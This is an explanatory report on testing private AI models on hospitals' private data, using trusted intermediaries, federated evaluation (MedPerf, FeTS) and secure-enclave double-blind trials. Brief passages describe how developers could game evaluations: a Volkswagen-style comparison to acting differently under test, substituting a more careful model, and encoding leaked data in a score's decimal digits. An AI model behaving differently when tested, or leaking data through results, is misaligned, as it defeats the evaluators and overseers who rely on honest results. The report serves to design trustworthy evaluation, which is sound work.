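A thief who breaks into an intermediary may get both halves, along with those of its other clients. The added risk depends on how long the copies stay there. Suppose an intermediary has a 1% chance per year of having whatever it holds stolen. A developer that leaves its weights there all year adds about one percentage point to its own risk of theft. If the copy exists for only two weeks, and thieves are equally likely to strike at any time, it adds 0.04 points. The assumption about timing is optimistic, because a busy intermediary always holds some client's model and thieves may wait for a valuable one to arrive.

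UK AISI limits access to named staff who need it, gives each company and each test a code name, and pays for regular attempts to break into its systems. Hosted access further reduces the possible loss, because a thief with an API key, like the one stolen from METR, can run up a large bill but can't copy the weights directly.

Deletion is harder to verify, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. A certificate or log covers only the copies the intermediary knows about. The developer could send encrypted weights and withdraw the key after the test, which would make the stored file useless. But an ordinary machine must decrypt the weights to run them, and somebody could copy them then. Hosted access avoids this problem for the weights, but not for the patients' notes. The intermediary also has secrets to protect. For example, UK AISI wants developers to guarantee that they will not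 log its test questions.

An intermediary may also have reasons to favour one side, such as being paid by it. The AI Verify Foundation tells participants in its Sandbox that testing firms may use the exercise to win business. The Foundation's *What's next?* records that firms in the earlier pilot asked for formal accreditation, and for standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result. Singapore announced an accreditation programme in May 2026. Accreditation should help deployers find competent testers, but a tester that hopes for repeat business will still want to please its client.

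Governments have interests too. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute could not require access, because developers provide it voluntarily.

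The American centre, now apparently called CAISSI, has moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government has also kept its voluntary framework for testing advanced models secret since finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This weakens the argument from accountability, because outsiders cannot check a tester that publishes neither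 its rules nor its findings.

### Moving the model or moving the tester

In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes practised joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). There was no secret to protect, but even a public model of that size is awkward to move. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has only 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the intermediary would need a second server or a compressed version of the model.

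If the model is secret, the intermediary would also need the developer's inference code and filters, set up exactly as they are for customers. If it compressed the weights or left out a filter, it would be testing a different system from the one the hospital uses.

Defenders of the intermediary can reply that its staff could instead work in a locked room at the developer's premises, using the same serving software and filters that customers get. The weights would never leave the building, so the intermediary would have no copy to delete.

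However, the hospital's prompt and notes would then have to enter the developer's building and be processed on a machine the developer controls. The intermediary could keep the checker and the answer key on its own laptop, but that protects little more than an ordinary test through the interface does. To hide the notes as well, the intermediary would have to take control of a machine, disconnect it from the network, and have both sides watch while somebody wiped the disks at the end.

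That is feasible for an occasional test of an important model but much less practical for routine use. If 200 hospitals each wanted a two-week test of six new versions a year, the developer would need about 46 such rooms in constant use. An outside tester with an interface key is therefore the realistic intermediary for most hospitals. Under that arrangement, the notes are on the developer's servers during the test.

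## Sending the model to the deployer's data

Patients' notes can stay in the hospital if the developer sends the model there. In federated evaluation, the developer packages its model as a program, and each participating hospital runs the program on its own records and sends back only the scores. Because the program includes the model, it can write new drafts on the hospital's computers as well as check stored ones.

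The main attraction of federated evaluation is that patient records never leave the hospital. *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) lists the work a hospital must do before it can share records for AI testing. The hospital has to find the right patients, convert the files to a standard format, remove identifying details, have experts label the records, get legal approval, agree on a licence and transfer everything securely. Federated evaluation removes the need for the licence and the transfer, but experts still have to label the records, which is expensive.

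The second attraction is that the model is tested on data from the people it will serve. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, and even a scanner upgrade can change the images enough to affect a model's performance. Hospitals that would never pool their records can also provide a much larger test set together than any of them could alone. For a rare disease, that may be the only way to get enough cases.

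### How it differs from federated training

Federated evaluation grew out of federated training. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and returns the changed weights. A coordinator averages the changes, sends out the combined model, and repeats the cycle many times. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* describes a model trained this way on 6,314 brain tumour cases from 71 sites. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target.

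Training poses a greater privacy risk than evaluation because the changed weights are a large set of numbers derived from patients' records, and some of the patients' information may be recoverable from them. This is partly why Karargyris and colleagues started with evaluation. In evaluation the model stays fixed, and a hospital can return a few numbers that its staff can read before sending.

Training across many hospitals also makes separate evaluation more necessary. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns that such training can make a model's accuracy unexpectedly uneven.

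### How MedPerf works

MedPerf is open-source software for federated evaluation, built through MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that also runs widely used tests of AI hardware. Karargyris and colleagues divide the work among a benchmark group, the hospitals that own the data, the developers that own the models, and the organisation that runs the platform.

The benchmark group goes first. It may include doctors, patient representatives, regulators and the hospitals themselves. The group chooses a clinical problem and a patient population, and decides how experts should label the cases and how to score the answers. It then supplies one program to prepare the data, another to calculate the scores, and a complete example that uses public or artificial records.

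Each hospital selects its patients, runs the preparation program and has its experts write the correct answers. It registers the dataset with the platform by sending a digital fingerprint, and the records stay at the hospital. The fingerprint can show whether the records were changed later, but not whether the hospital picked typical patients.

The developer adapts the group's example so that its own model reads the same input files and writes its answers in the same format. It packs the model and the supporting software the model needs into a *container*, which should run the same way on different hospitals' computers. Once the benchmark group approves the model, the platform notifies the hospitals that the model is available.

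An administrator at each hospital downloads the container, checks it for safety and approves the run. The developer's code has no network access and can reach only certain files. When it finishes, the benchmark group's scoring program compares the model's answers with the hospital's labels. The administrator reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. The platform combines the results from all the hospitals, and the benchmark group's policy determines who sees them.

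Separating the model from the scoring program protects the hospital against a developer smuggling records out, because the developer's code never writes the numbers that leave the hospital. A malicious developer could still design the model to leak information through deliberate errors, but an accuracy score over 800 cases can take only 801 values, so it can carry less than ten bits of information.

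The final approval protects privacy but also lets a hospital withhold an embarrassing result, such as a low score that might make its record-keeping look poor. Anyone publishing the combined results should therefore say how many hospitals agreed to take part and how many returned scores.

### The tumour segmentation challenge

The largest published test of this kind concerns glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, reports on the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge, a competition in which models outline tumours on brain scans. One part of the competition simulated federated training on a single machine, and the other used MedPerf to send finished models to hospitals.

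The organisers evaluated 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents. Five models were new entries, and the other 36 came from a 2021 contest that used the same training images. Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed none of those images. Before sending out the new entries, the organisers ran each one in an isolated environment to check that it worked and did not use too much memory or time.

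They scored the outlines partly with the Dice coefficient,

*D* = 2|*Y* ∩ *Ŷ*| / (|*Y*| + |*Ŷ*|),

where *Y* is the region that the experts marked and *Ŷ* is the region that the model marked. If each region contains 1,000 small cubes of the scan and they share 900, the score is 0.9. Two experts who outline the same tumour typically score about 0.83 against each other.

At most institutions, the top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9. But the models did noticeably worse at several institutions, mostly on the tumour's core and on the part that lights up with contrast dye. The best models' scores differed much more between institutions than between models at the same institution. A hospital choosing among the leading models would have learned more from testing them on its own scans than from the ranking.

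The top model failed on some scans even from institutions that had supplied training images, so unfamiliar institutions did not explain every failure. The organisers looked at some of the failures and found three common kinds. The model mistook signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, missed small bright spots separate from the main tumour, or marked seemingly random areas near the bright region as dead tissue.

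They could examine these failures only in the part of the test set they held centrally. For the other hospitals, they had scores but no images, and often little information about the patients or scanners. Because the data stay at the hospitals, the coordinator of a federated evaluation, unlike a trusted intermediary, has to ask each hospital to investigate its own failed cases.

After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share 1,201 of their test cases. An organiser checked the experts' outlines by eye and found major errors in 125 of them (10.4%). In 43 cases the outline wrongly included blood, which also looks bright on the scans. The results did not change significantly when the organisers removed the faulty cases, perhaps because the training images contained similar errors.

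The hospitals' outlines may also favour models similar to those used to draft them. Many of the experts began with outlines drawn by three older models and then corrected them. One of the three used a design called nnU-Net, as did seven of the ten top-ranked models in the competition. nnU-Net is a strong design, so its success is not evidence of bias.

Setting up the software took several weeks, and the organisers solved most faults remotely, through log files, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, a common container program, so the organisers had to convert the entries to another format. Because of technical faults, five institutions ran only some of the models, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking. The computing was easier, as all 41 models needed only 86 hours to process 100 patients on one graphics chip, or about 75 seconds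 per patient for each model.

### The follow-up study with more than 50 institutions

A second study, FeTS 2.0, covers patients already treated for glioblastoma. By August 2024, 51 institutions had registered datasets, according to MLCommons. RANO's *Federated Learning for Postoperative Segmentation of Treated glioblastoma (FL-PoST)* sets out what each institution must do. Staff find suitable patients, select four types of scan for each, and process the scans with the study's software. Existing models draw a first outline, and an expert corrects it by hand.

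Most of these institutions supplied training data but did not take part in the final evaluation. MLCommons reports that the study trained its model on 10,208 scans at 53 data sites on five continents, then evaluated it on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe. The announcement does not include scores. When they are published, they will provide little direct evidence of how the model performs in Asia, South America or Australia, even though sites there helped train it.

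The evaluation seems to have been easier to run than the 2022 competition. Evan Calabrese, the study's principal investigator, said the seven sites used a new browser interface without significant support delays. His comment is a testimonial on the software maker's website, but it concerns the problem that took up weeks in the earlier study.

Preparing the data remained a bottleneck. Each institution usually assigned its own expert to outline the tumours in its scans, and these experts varied in experience. MLCommons was considering several remedies, including a central pool of experts who would label every hospital's scans remotely. That would make the labels more consistent, but it would also let outsiders see the scans, which federated evaluation is meant to avoid.

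### What a pooled score hides

Suppose three hospitals test the same model on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

| Hospital | Cases | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| B | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| C | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 925 | 92.5% |

The model gets two in five patients wrong at hospital C, though the pooled score looks good. If it got every patient there wrong, the pooled score would still be 89.5%. And if C didn't upload its result, the pooled score would rise to 94.2%.

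One alternative is to give each hospital equal weight, as the FeTS organisers did in their ranking. The average is then 81.7%, which at least suggests that something is wrong. However, equal weighting gives a lot of influence to hospitals with very few cases. In the training data for the competition's next edition, 19 of 26 sites have fewer than 50 cases and the smallest has four (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026, *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge*). A model that is right only half the time has a 6% chance of a perfect score on four cases.

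Hospital C cannot judge from either average whether to use the model. It needs its own score and the number of cases behind it. With 30 correct answers out of 50, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. The sample is small but large enough to show a serious problem.

It does not show what the problem is. Hospital C's answer key may contain mistakes. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases and the key is wrong in a share *e*, independently of the model's errors, the measured score on a yes-or-no question is

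*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If the model's true accuracy were 95% and 10% of the key were wrong, the model would score 86%. A drop that size could easily change how two hospitals or two models rank. But the score would fall to 60% only if about 39% of the key were wrong, so ordinary carelessness could not explain hospital C's result.

Differences in the patients could explain all three scores. Suppose the model gets every routine case right and half of the difficult ones. If 80 of A's 800 cases are difficult, 30 of B's 150 and 40 of C's 50, the scores are 95%, 90% and 60%. In that case, the model works equally well at all three hospitals on the same kind of patient, but C has a larger share of difficult cases. C still should not rely on the model, but adjusting it to C's scanners would not help.

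Data preparation can also distort the comparison. The FeTS scans go through several steps before a model receives them, including image alignment and skull removal. If skull removal fails at one hospital, the model may appear to have failed. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out that MedPerf leaves each benchmark's preparation program to reconcile hospitals' differing data definitions, rather than imposing one set on all of them. For discharge summaries, the program would have to handle one hospital that records allergies in a coded list and another that often leaves them in nurses' notes.

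Cleaning up such differences makes the comparison fairer but can make the test less realistic. If the program moves every allergy into a coded list before the test but the live product doesn't, the score will be too high. The preparation steps should therefore match those the hospital will use every day.

A hospital's score can be almost meaningless when all its patients have the same kind of tumour. Models in the next FeTS competition will have to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour, but 18 of the 26 training sites have patients with only one kind. At a site with only gliomas, a program that always answers "glioma" scores 100%. Tang and colleagues plan to score entries by averaging the accuracy for each tumour type, so that the more common type doesn't dominate the result.

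A useful report would give, for every hospital, the number of cases and correct answers, the share of difficult cases, how patients were chosen, who labelled the cases and what software prepared the data. It should also count crashes and missing answers, and break down the results by type of patient where the groups are large enough. A score for a very small group, such as two or three patients, may reveal something about them.

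MedPerf's original design makes such reporting less likely. To protect privacy, Karargyris and colleagues proposed combining the hospitals' results before releasing them. In the example above, readers would see only the 92.5%. The FeTS organisers found a better compromise by publishing each site's results under a code number, so that readers could see the failing sites without learning which hospitals they were.

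### The hospital gets a copy of the model

Federated evaluation protects the hospital much better than the developer. In the standard version of MedPerf, the hospital downloads the model in a container to its own computer. The container makes the model easy to install, but it doesn't stop a technician who controls the machine from copying the weights. The developer has to rely on a contract and on the hospital's security to prevent this.

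Ordinary AI competitions have the same weakness. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) notes that they reveal the entrants' weights to whoever runs the test. Federated evaluation creates more copies of the model. If each of 32 hospitals had a 1% chance of having its copy stolen, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 28%. A company that sells access to its model probably won't accept that risk, though a university team competing for a prize may.

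In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that runs in secure enclaves. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that it runs on Nvidia H100 chips in Google's servers, and that the hardware encrypts the memory while the model is working. Before the patient data becomes available, the system supplies cryptographic proof that it is running the approved code. The hospital, the developer and Google should each be unable to see the others' material.

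The patients' scans now have to go to a machine in Google's data centre. The hospital therefore gives up the simplest protection in the original design, keeping the records in the building, and relies on the hardware to protect them instead. The change may be small for a hospital that already keeps its scans with a cloud provider.

Little evidence about the new version is public. Mitchell says the FeTS researchers are already using it, and that one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. He does not say how many hospitals or cases were involved, or make clear whether those two scores came from enclave runs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Double Blind Evals* that MedPerf has evaluated encrypted imaging models in a Google Cloud enclave, but several of them work for Google or MLCommons. The launch shows that the system exists and has run real models,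 but not yet how often it fails, what it costs a hospital, or whether a small hospital could manage it without help.

### How far this works for language models

The approach carries over easily to language models whose weights are public. A hospital can download such a model and test it with its own prompt, records and checker, without the developer's agreement. The main limit is hardware. Each FeTS model ran on one graphics chip, but a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs far more.

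Developers of the most valuable private models are unlikely to send them to hospitals. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received the unprotected weights of a leading model so that it could keep its test questions secret. A developer might more plausibly send a smaller model built for a single task, such as checking summaries for missing allergies. The developer would lose less if somebody copied it, and the hospital could run it on modest equipment.

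Tests of private language models therefore usually send the questions to the model. *MedBench v4* (2025) describes a Chinese medical testing platform that sends randomised questions to the developer's interface, or lets the developer download the questions, run its model privately and upload the model's answers. In both cases, the correct answers stay on the platform's server, but the developer receives the questions, which in a hospital's test would be patients' notes.

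An enclave could protect both a private language model and the notes, as it does for the imaging models in MedPerf. Trask and colleagues tested one of Google's lighter models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a machine with one H100 chip. A larger model would need protection that covers many chips and the connections between them.

Scoring would also be harder than in the tumour studies, where a program can quickly compare two outlines. A discharge summary needs a doctor to read it, or at least a reliable list of what it should contain. If each hospital's doctors grade their own summaries, a strict hospital and a lenient one will report different failure rates for the same model. The benchmark group could reduce this discrepancy by sending every hospital the same 50 invented summaries to grade and comparing the marks.

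The package would also have to contain more than the weights. At Imperial College Healthcare, a default content filter blocked the clinical notes. If a developer shipped its model without the filter, the hospital's test would run smoothly, and the filter would start blocking summaries only after launch.

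## How a secure enclave lets two parties test without showing their assets

Every arrangement so far requires somebody to hand over something private and trust the recipient. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside tests of private models will remain open to doubt until both sides can keep their assets private.

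They define the problem with four sets. *P*ₘ is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *P*ₑ is what the evaluator wants to keep private. *R*ₘ is what the owner requires from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ is what the evaluator requires from the owner. A mutual privacy problem exists when

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅,

or in words, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. It is easy to see what an evaluator might need, such as details of how the developer trained the model. The developer's need is less obvious, because it can run a test without reading the questions. But it also wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and storing everything securely. The simplest way to find out is to watch, and then it sees the questions.

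### Is mutual privacy necessary?

Evaluators have reasons to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. Outside the test, the emission controls worked less well. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

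Some evaluators already hold questions back. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set because the questions had to pass through OpenAI's interface.

Bucknall and colleagues criticise many secure testing proposals for protecting only the developer. One would let outsiders run many kinds of analysis on a private model, but the owner would have to read and approve all their code. Others rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a test result without disclosing the weights, but they assume that the developer can see the whole test. Proposals to give evaluators deeper access on the developer's own servers also protect only the developer. Evaluators have little power to demand better, since most testing is voluntary and a developer can refuse terms it dislikes.

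Even so, "necessary" seems too strong. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced an enclave test for Google DeepMind but acknowledged that contracts and no-logging arrangements "have long kept external test prompts confidential". A developer has an interest in saying so, and the canary study found that such promises can fail without the customer noticing. But testers have found faults under ordinary contracts, as in Singapore's pilot. A hospital can also draw new records for every test, so a leak of the old ones would harm patients but wouldn't spoil the next test. The case for mutual privacy is much stronger for secret questions that an evaluator wants to reuse and for those that contain dangerous information.

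Secrecy can also make a test worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic read the report and realised it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give evaluators more information and access without seeing the test, and that independence may be worth some duplicated effort. That is reasonable, but Anthropic recognised what it could have offered only after reading the report, so it might not have known what to send beforehand.

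If both sides want to keep their secrets, an enclave can replace a human intermediary, who could read or copy the material. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, apply this idea to rival states, which may be unable to find an inspector they all trust. They propose tamper-proof chips that would reveal only the final result of a test. Today's data centres already have enclaves, though these are more limited than the proposed chips.

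### How an enclave proves what it is running

On an ordinary rented server, anyone with enough control over the machine, including the cloud company's staff, can copy the notes, the answers and the weights from its memory. An enclave encrypts this data so these people can't read it, and lets its users check the software inside.

The protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues note that the protection fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates.

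Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who removed the memory and read it directly should find only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Large models run mostly on AI chips, so the protection has to cover those chips as well as the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the main processor decrypts the data inside its own enclave, then encrypts it again for a second enclave in the AI chip. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the encryption also covers the links between AI chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This removes one obstacle to testing models too large for a single chip.

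The hospital also needs to know what the enclave will do with its notes, which encryption alone can't show. The machine therefore *measures* its software as it starts. Each layer computes a digital fingerprint of the next before handing over control, from the first layer through the operating system to the test application, so a change in any layer can be detected.

The chip then signs a report, called the *attestation*, that contains the fingerprints. The cloud operator cannot forge this report without the chip's private key, but it could, for example, save a genuine one on Monday, restart the machine with different software on Tuesday, and send the hospital the old report. To prevent this, the hospital sends a new long random number each time it requests a report, and the chip must include that number in the signed report, so Monday's report won't contain the number the hospital chose on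 Tuesday.

The operator could also forward a fresh report from a proper enclave and then collect the hospital's data on another machine. To prevent this, the report includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The hospital uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that only the enclave can read.

The hospital compares every fingerprint with the value it expects before sending anything, and the developer does the same before releasing the weights. If the developer has already stored an encrypted copy of the weights in the cloud, it has to release only the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key server that checks the attestation and then encrypts the key so that only the attested enclave can use it.

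A cloud company's key service is convenient, but anyone who can edit its rules, such as a thief with an administrator's password or the cloud company itself, can arrange to receive the key. The developer can avoid this risk by running a key server on its own machines, but it must then build the server securely and make sure it checks attestations correctly.

### The trusted computing base and reproducible builds

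The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for this protection to hold. A signed report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the software included a remote login service, an administrator could log in after the hospital's check and change the program, and the fingerprints taken at the start would still match. Enclave builders therefore remove remote login, disable the keyboard and screen, and block or restrict outgoing messages.

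The hospital's experts can look for such problems by reading the source code. However, the enclave runs a compiled version of that code, and the fingerprint identifies only the compiled version. Unless the hospital can confirm that this version was built from the source code, it knows only that the enclave is running some fixed program, which may not be the one its experts read.

A *reproducible build* links the fingerprint to the source code, because anyone who compiles that code in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical file and therefore the same fingerprint. Ordinary builds often produce different files for trivial reasons, such as the compiler adding the date and time.

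If the developer compiles the test program alone, the hospital cannot rule out an extra line that copies its notes. If the hospital compiles it, the developer has the same worry about its weights. With a reproducible build, either side can compile the program because the other can repeat the build and check that the fingerprints match. A small hospital could ask a specialist to repeat the build. One honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substituted program by publishing it.

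Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program. Google's enclave system, which hosted the Gemini trial, does not meet this requirement because its build process uses signing keys that outsiders do not have. Where an exact rebuild is impossible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source code.

Only the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, including the processor's internal code. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because users already rely on the same manufacturer to vouch for the attestation. They add that every customer gets the same version of this code, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one hospital.

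The parties could rely less on one manufacturer by repeating the test on a second make of hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attestable Audits* that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. If each make had an independent 2% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker could fake both results would be 0.04%. But breaking either make would expose the weights and the notes, and the chance of that would be about 4%.

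### Two users also need protection from each other

An enclave that protects one customer from a cloud operator does not automatically protect two customers from each other. If the developer wrote a test program that emailed all of the deployer's notes to the developer's staff, the enclave would run it as written. The developer would get the notes even though the cloud operator saw nothing and the attestation was accurate.

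Both users agree on the program before either sends any data. In the standard example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They choose a short, open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with this program. Each then checks the attestation, sends their balance over an encrypted connection and receives the answer.

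Even this answer reveals something, because a millionaire with $40 million who turns out to be the poorer one learns that the other has more than $40 million. If the program allowed repeated comparisons, a dishonest millionaire could enter a series of false balances to narrow down the other's fortune. Each comparison can halve the remaining range, so 30 would be enough to find any balance up to $1 billion to the nearest dollar. The two should therefore agree on the number of runs as well as the program. They also have to accept that the enclave cannot check whether a balance is true.

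The hospital and the developer could use the same method if they were willing to show each other their code. An agreed program would load the model, run it on the notes, apply the hospital's checker and return the number of missed allergies. The weights and notes would be the private inputs.

### When the code is secret too

The developer's inference code contains trade secrets, and the hospital may want to hide how it grades the answers, so neither can read the whole program and approve it.

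The first difficulty is writing code that works with an asset its author has never seen. Each side can supply a *mock* version of its asset, as EleutherAI did with its training data. The hospital could provide notes about invented patients in its usual format, and the developer could provide a dummy model that accepts the same requests as the real one but returns meaningless text. Each side uses the other's mock asset to find and fix errors before the real test. If the model uses a standard interface, the developer can name that interface instead of supplying a dummy model.

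Both parties must then approve the code. In the Gemini trial, they did so through PySyft, OpenMined's software, which runs a program only after both sides have approved it.

Approval works only if reviewers notice harmful code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security notice, reports that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations and did not properly isolate approved code from the rest of the server. A harmful line that reviewers missed could have given its author control of the server. The Gemini trial used a later version.

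Reviewers cannot inspect secret code, and it may leak data even if its author is honest. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* discusses a pharmaceutical company that runs a private algorithm on a hospital's patient records inside an enclave. A bug could make the algorithm write some of those records outside the protected memory. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) proposes first loading a publicly known checking program into the enclave. The hospital and the company both verify this checker by attestation. The checker then examines the private algorithm against agreed rules, without showing the algorithm to the hospital.

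Trask and colleagues use a similar idea for language models. They reason that even a secret program is built from basic operations that are not secret, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The developer can therefore reveal most of its code and black out the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the blacked-out parts use only operations on a permitted list, none of which can send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere it could escape from. The hospital can black out parts of its grading code under the same restriction.

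If the list and the tool are sound, the hospital knows that the hidden code cannot send the hospital's notes out over a network connection. This strongly protects against the most direct kind of theft without revealing to the hospital how the model is built.

Restricting the hidden code to a list of approved functions doesn't show that it does what the developer claims. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to run any language model, so the developer could substitute a more careful model than the one it sells without breaking the restriction. The list may also include unsafe functions by mistake, such as some that appear only to load a saved model but can also run instructions hidden in the file.

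Hidden code may also leak information through the agreed result. If the developer receives an average quality score with twelve decimal places, hidden code that can control the score could encode a patient's date of birth and a seven-digit record number in those digits. A whole-number count of failures can hold far less information, so it is much safer to release.

Another problem is that developers do not write their serving software with a permitted list in mind. For the Gemini trial, Google judged that removing all its proprietary operations would take too much engineering work. The evaluator accepted that the parties could not inspect or restrict all the code.

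Schnabl and colleagues avoid the need to approve each operation by running the secret model code and test code in a *sandbox*, an isolated area inside the enclave. Trusted software outside the sandbox publishes only one overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. This would probably suit a developer that cannot rewrite its serving software. However, both sides have to trust the sandbox to confine code they cannot read, and a single number does little to help the hospital find out what went wrong.

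### The seven steps of a double-blind test

The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has seven steps. In the hospital's case, it would work as follows.

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the hospital gathers its notes and test code, and they confirm that they want to run the test together.
2. One of them rents an enclave with an AI chip from a cloud company and starts it with the agreed operating system and PySyft.
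3. Each asks the enclave for a signed attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions through the enclave and finish their code.
5. Each uploads its private assets and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each receives the other's visible code, together with confirmation that the hidden parts use only permitted operations. Each then decides whether to approve it.
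7. After both approvals, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients.

The private assets enter the enclave at step 5, before either side has approved the other's code, so both rely on the software they checked at step 3 to keep the assets locked until they approve the code. A cautious developer could upload encrypted weights and withhold the key until it has approved the hospital's code.

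The party that rents the enclave gains only the power to switch it off, and still cannot read the other party's assets or run the test without approval. If the developer rents the enclave, it could interrupt a test, but it would not know how its model was performing unless partial results had left the enclave.

| | Developer | Hospital | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can prevent or stop the run | Yes, by refusing approval, or by switching off the enclave if it is the host | Yes, in the same ways | Yes, by switching off the machine |
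| Sees the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Sees the notes and system prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Sees the result | If the parties agreed to this | If the parties agreed to this | No |
| Learns the model's structure | Already knows it | Only from code that the developer leaves visible, or from indirect clues | No, apart from indirect clues |

When the parties submit their code, they choose who receives the results, which don't have to be a single score. In the Gemini trial, the evaluator received the model's answers and graded them itself. A hospital would probably want the same arrangement, because doctors have to read discharge summaries to judge them. The summaries are about the hospital's own patients, so it can receive them in full, while the developer receives only a count of the failures, or nothing.

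The model's structure is harder to hide than its weights. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues acknowledge in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the evaluator could see the whole structure in the earlier GPT-2 trial. The permitted list is meant to fix this by letting the developer black out the revealing parts of its code. The choice of machine still gives a clue to the model's size. If a model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and uses two bytes for each weight, the hospital can work out that it has fewer than 40 billion weights.

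## What enclave trials have done so far

Enclave trials have covered parts of the problem, but nobody has yet reported one that joined a developer's secret language model to a deployer's secret prompt, tools and user records. Developers have tested clinical models on hospitals' patient records, and MedPerf's enclave version now offers another way to do this. In 2024, three organisations rehearsed a language model test with public material. In 2026, two outside evaluators put secret questions to one of Google's commercial models.

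| Trial | Model | Other side's material | What was truly secret | What the participants published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscrowAI, 2021 | Clinical prediction models | Patient records at two institutions | Both, by the partners' account | The procedure, but no accuracy figures |
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology dataset | Neither | The procedure and how long it took |
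| AVERI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unused prompts from a safety benchmark | Both | The method, but no score |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Its own prompts on harmful content | Both | The method, but no score |

### Patient records on EscrowAI

EscrowAI is a commercial platform for testing medical AI inside secure enclaves. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) created the technology with Microsoft, Intel and the security company Fortanix, and BeeKeeperAI sells it. Despite its name, EscrowAI isn't third-party escrow. The company never takes possession of the records or the model, according to CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI*, a listing by the Coalition for Health AI.

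According to HIT Consultant (2020), the partners first planned to test a proven algorithm on simulated data. The algorithm identifies trauma patients who need a blood transfusion. In an account of the project, Microsoft reports that they were using real records by June 2021. The institution that held the records encrypted them and put them in its own part of Microsoft's cloud, and the developer sent an encrypted model there. Both were decrypted only inside an enclave on an Intel processor. The developer then received a report on the model's performance and a summary of the data, and the system deleted its copies of the records and the model. According to a Microsoft product sheet, the health system approves the report before it leaves the enclave.

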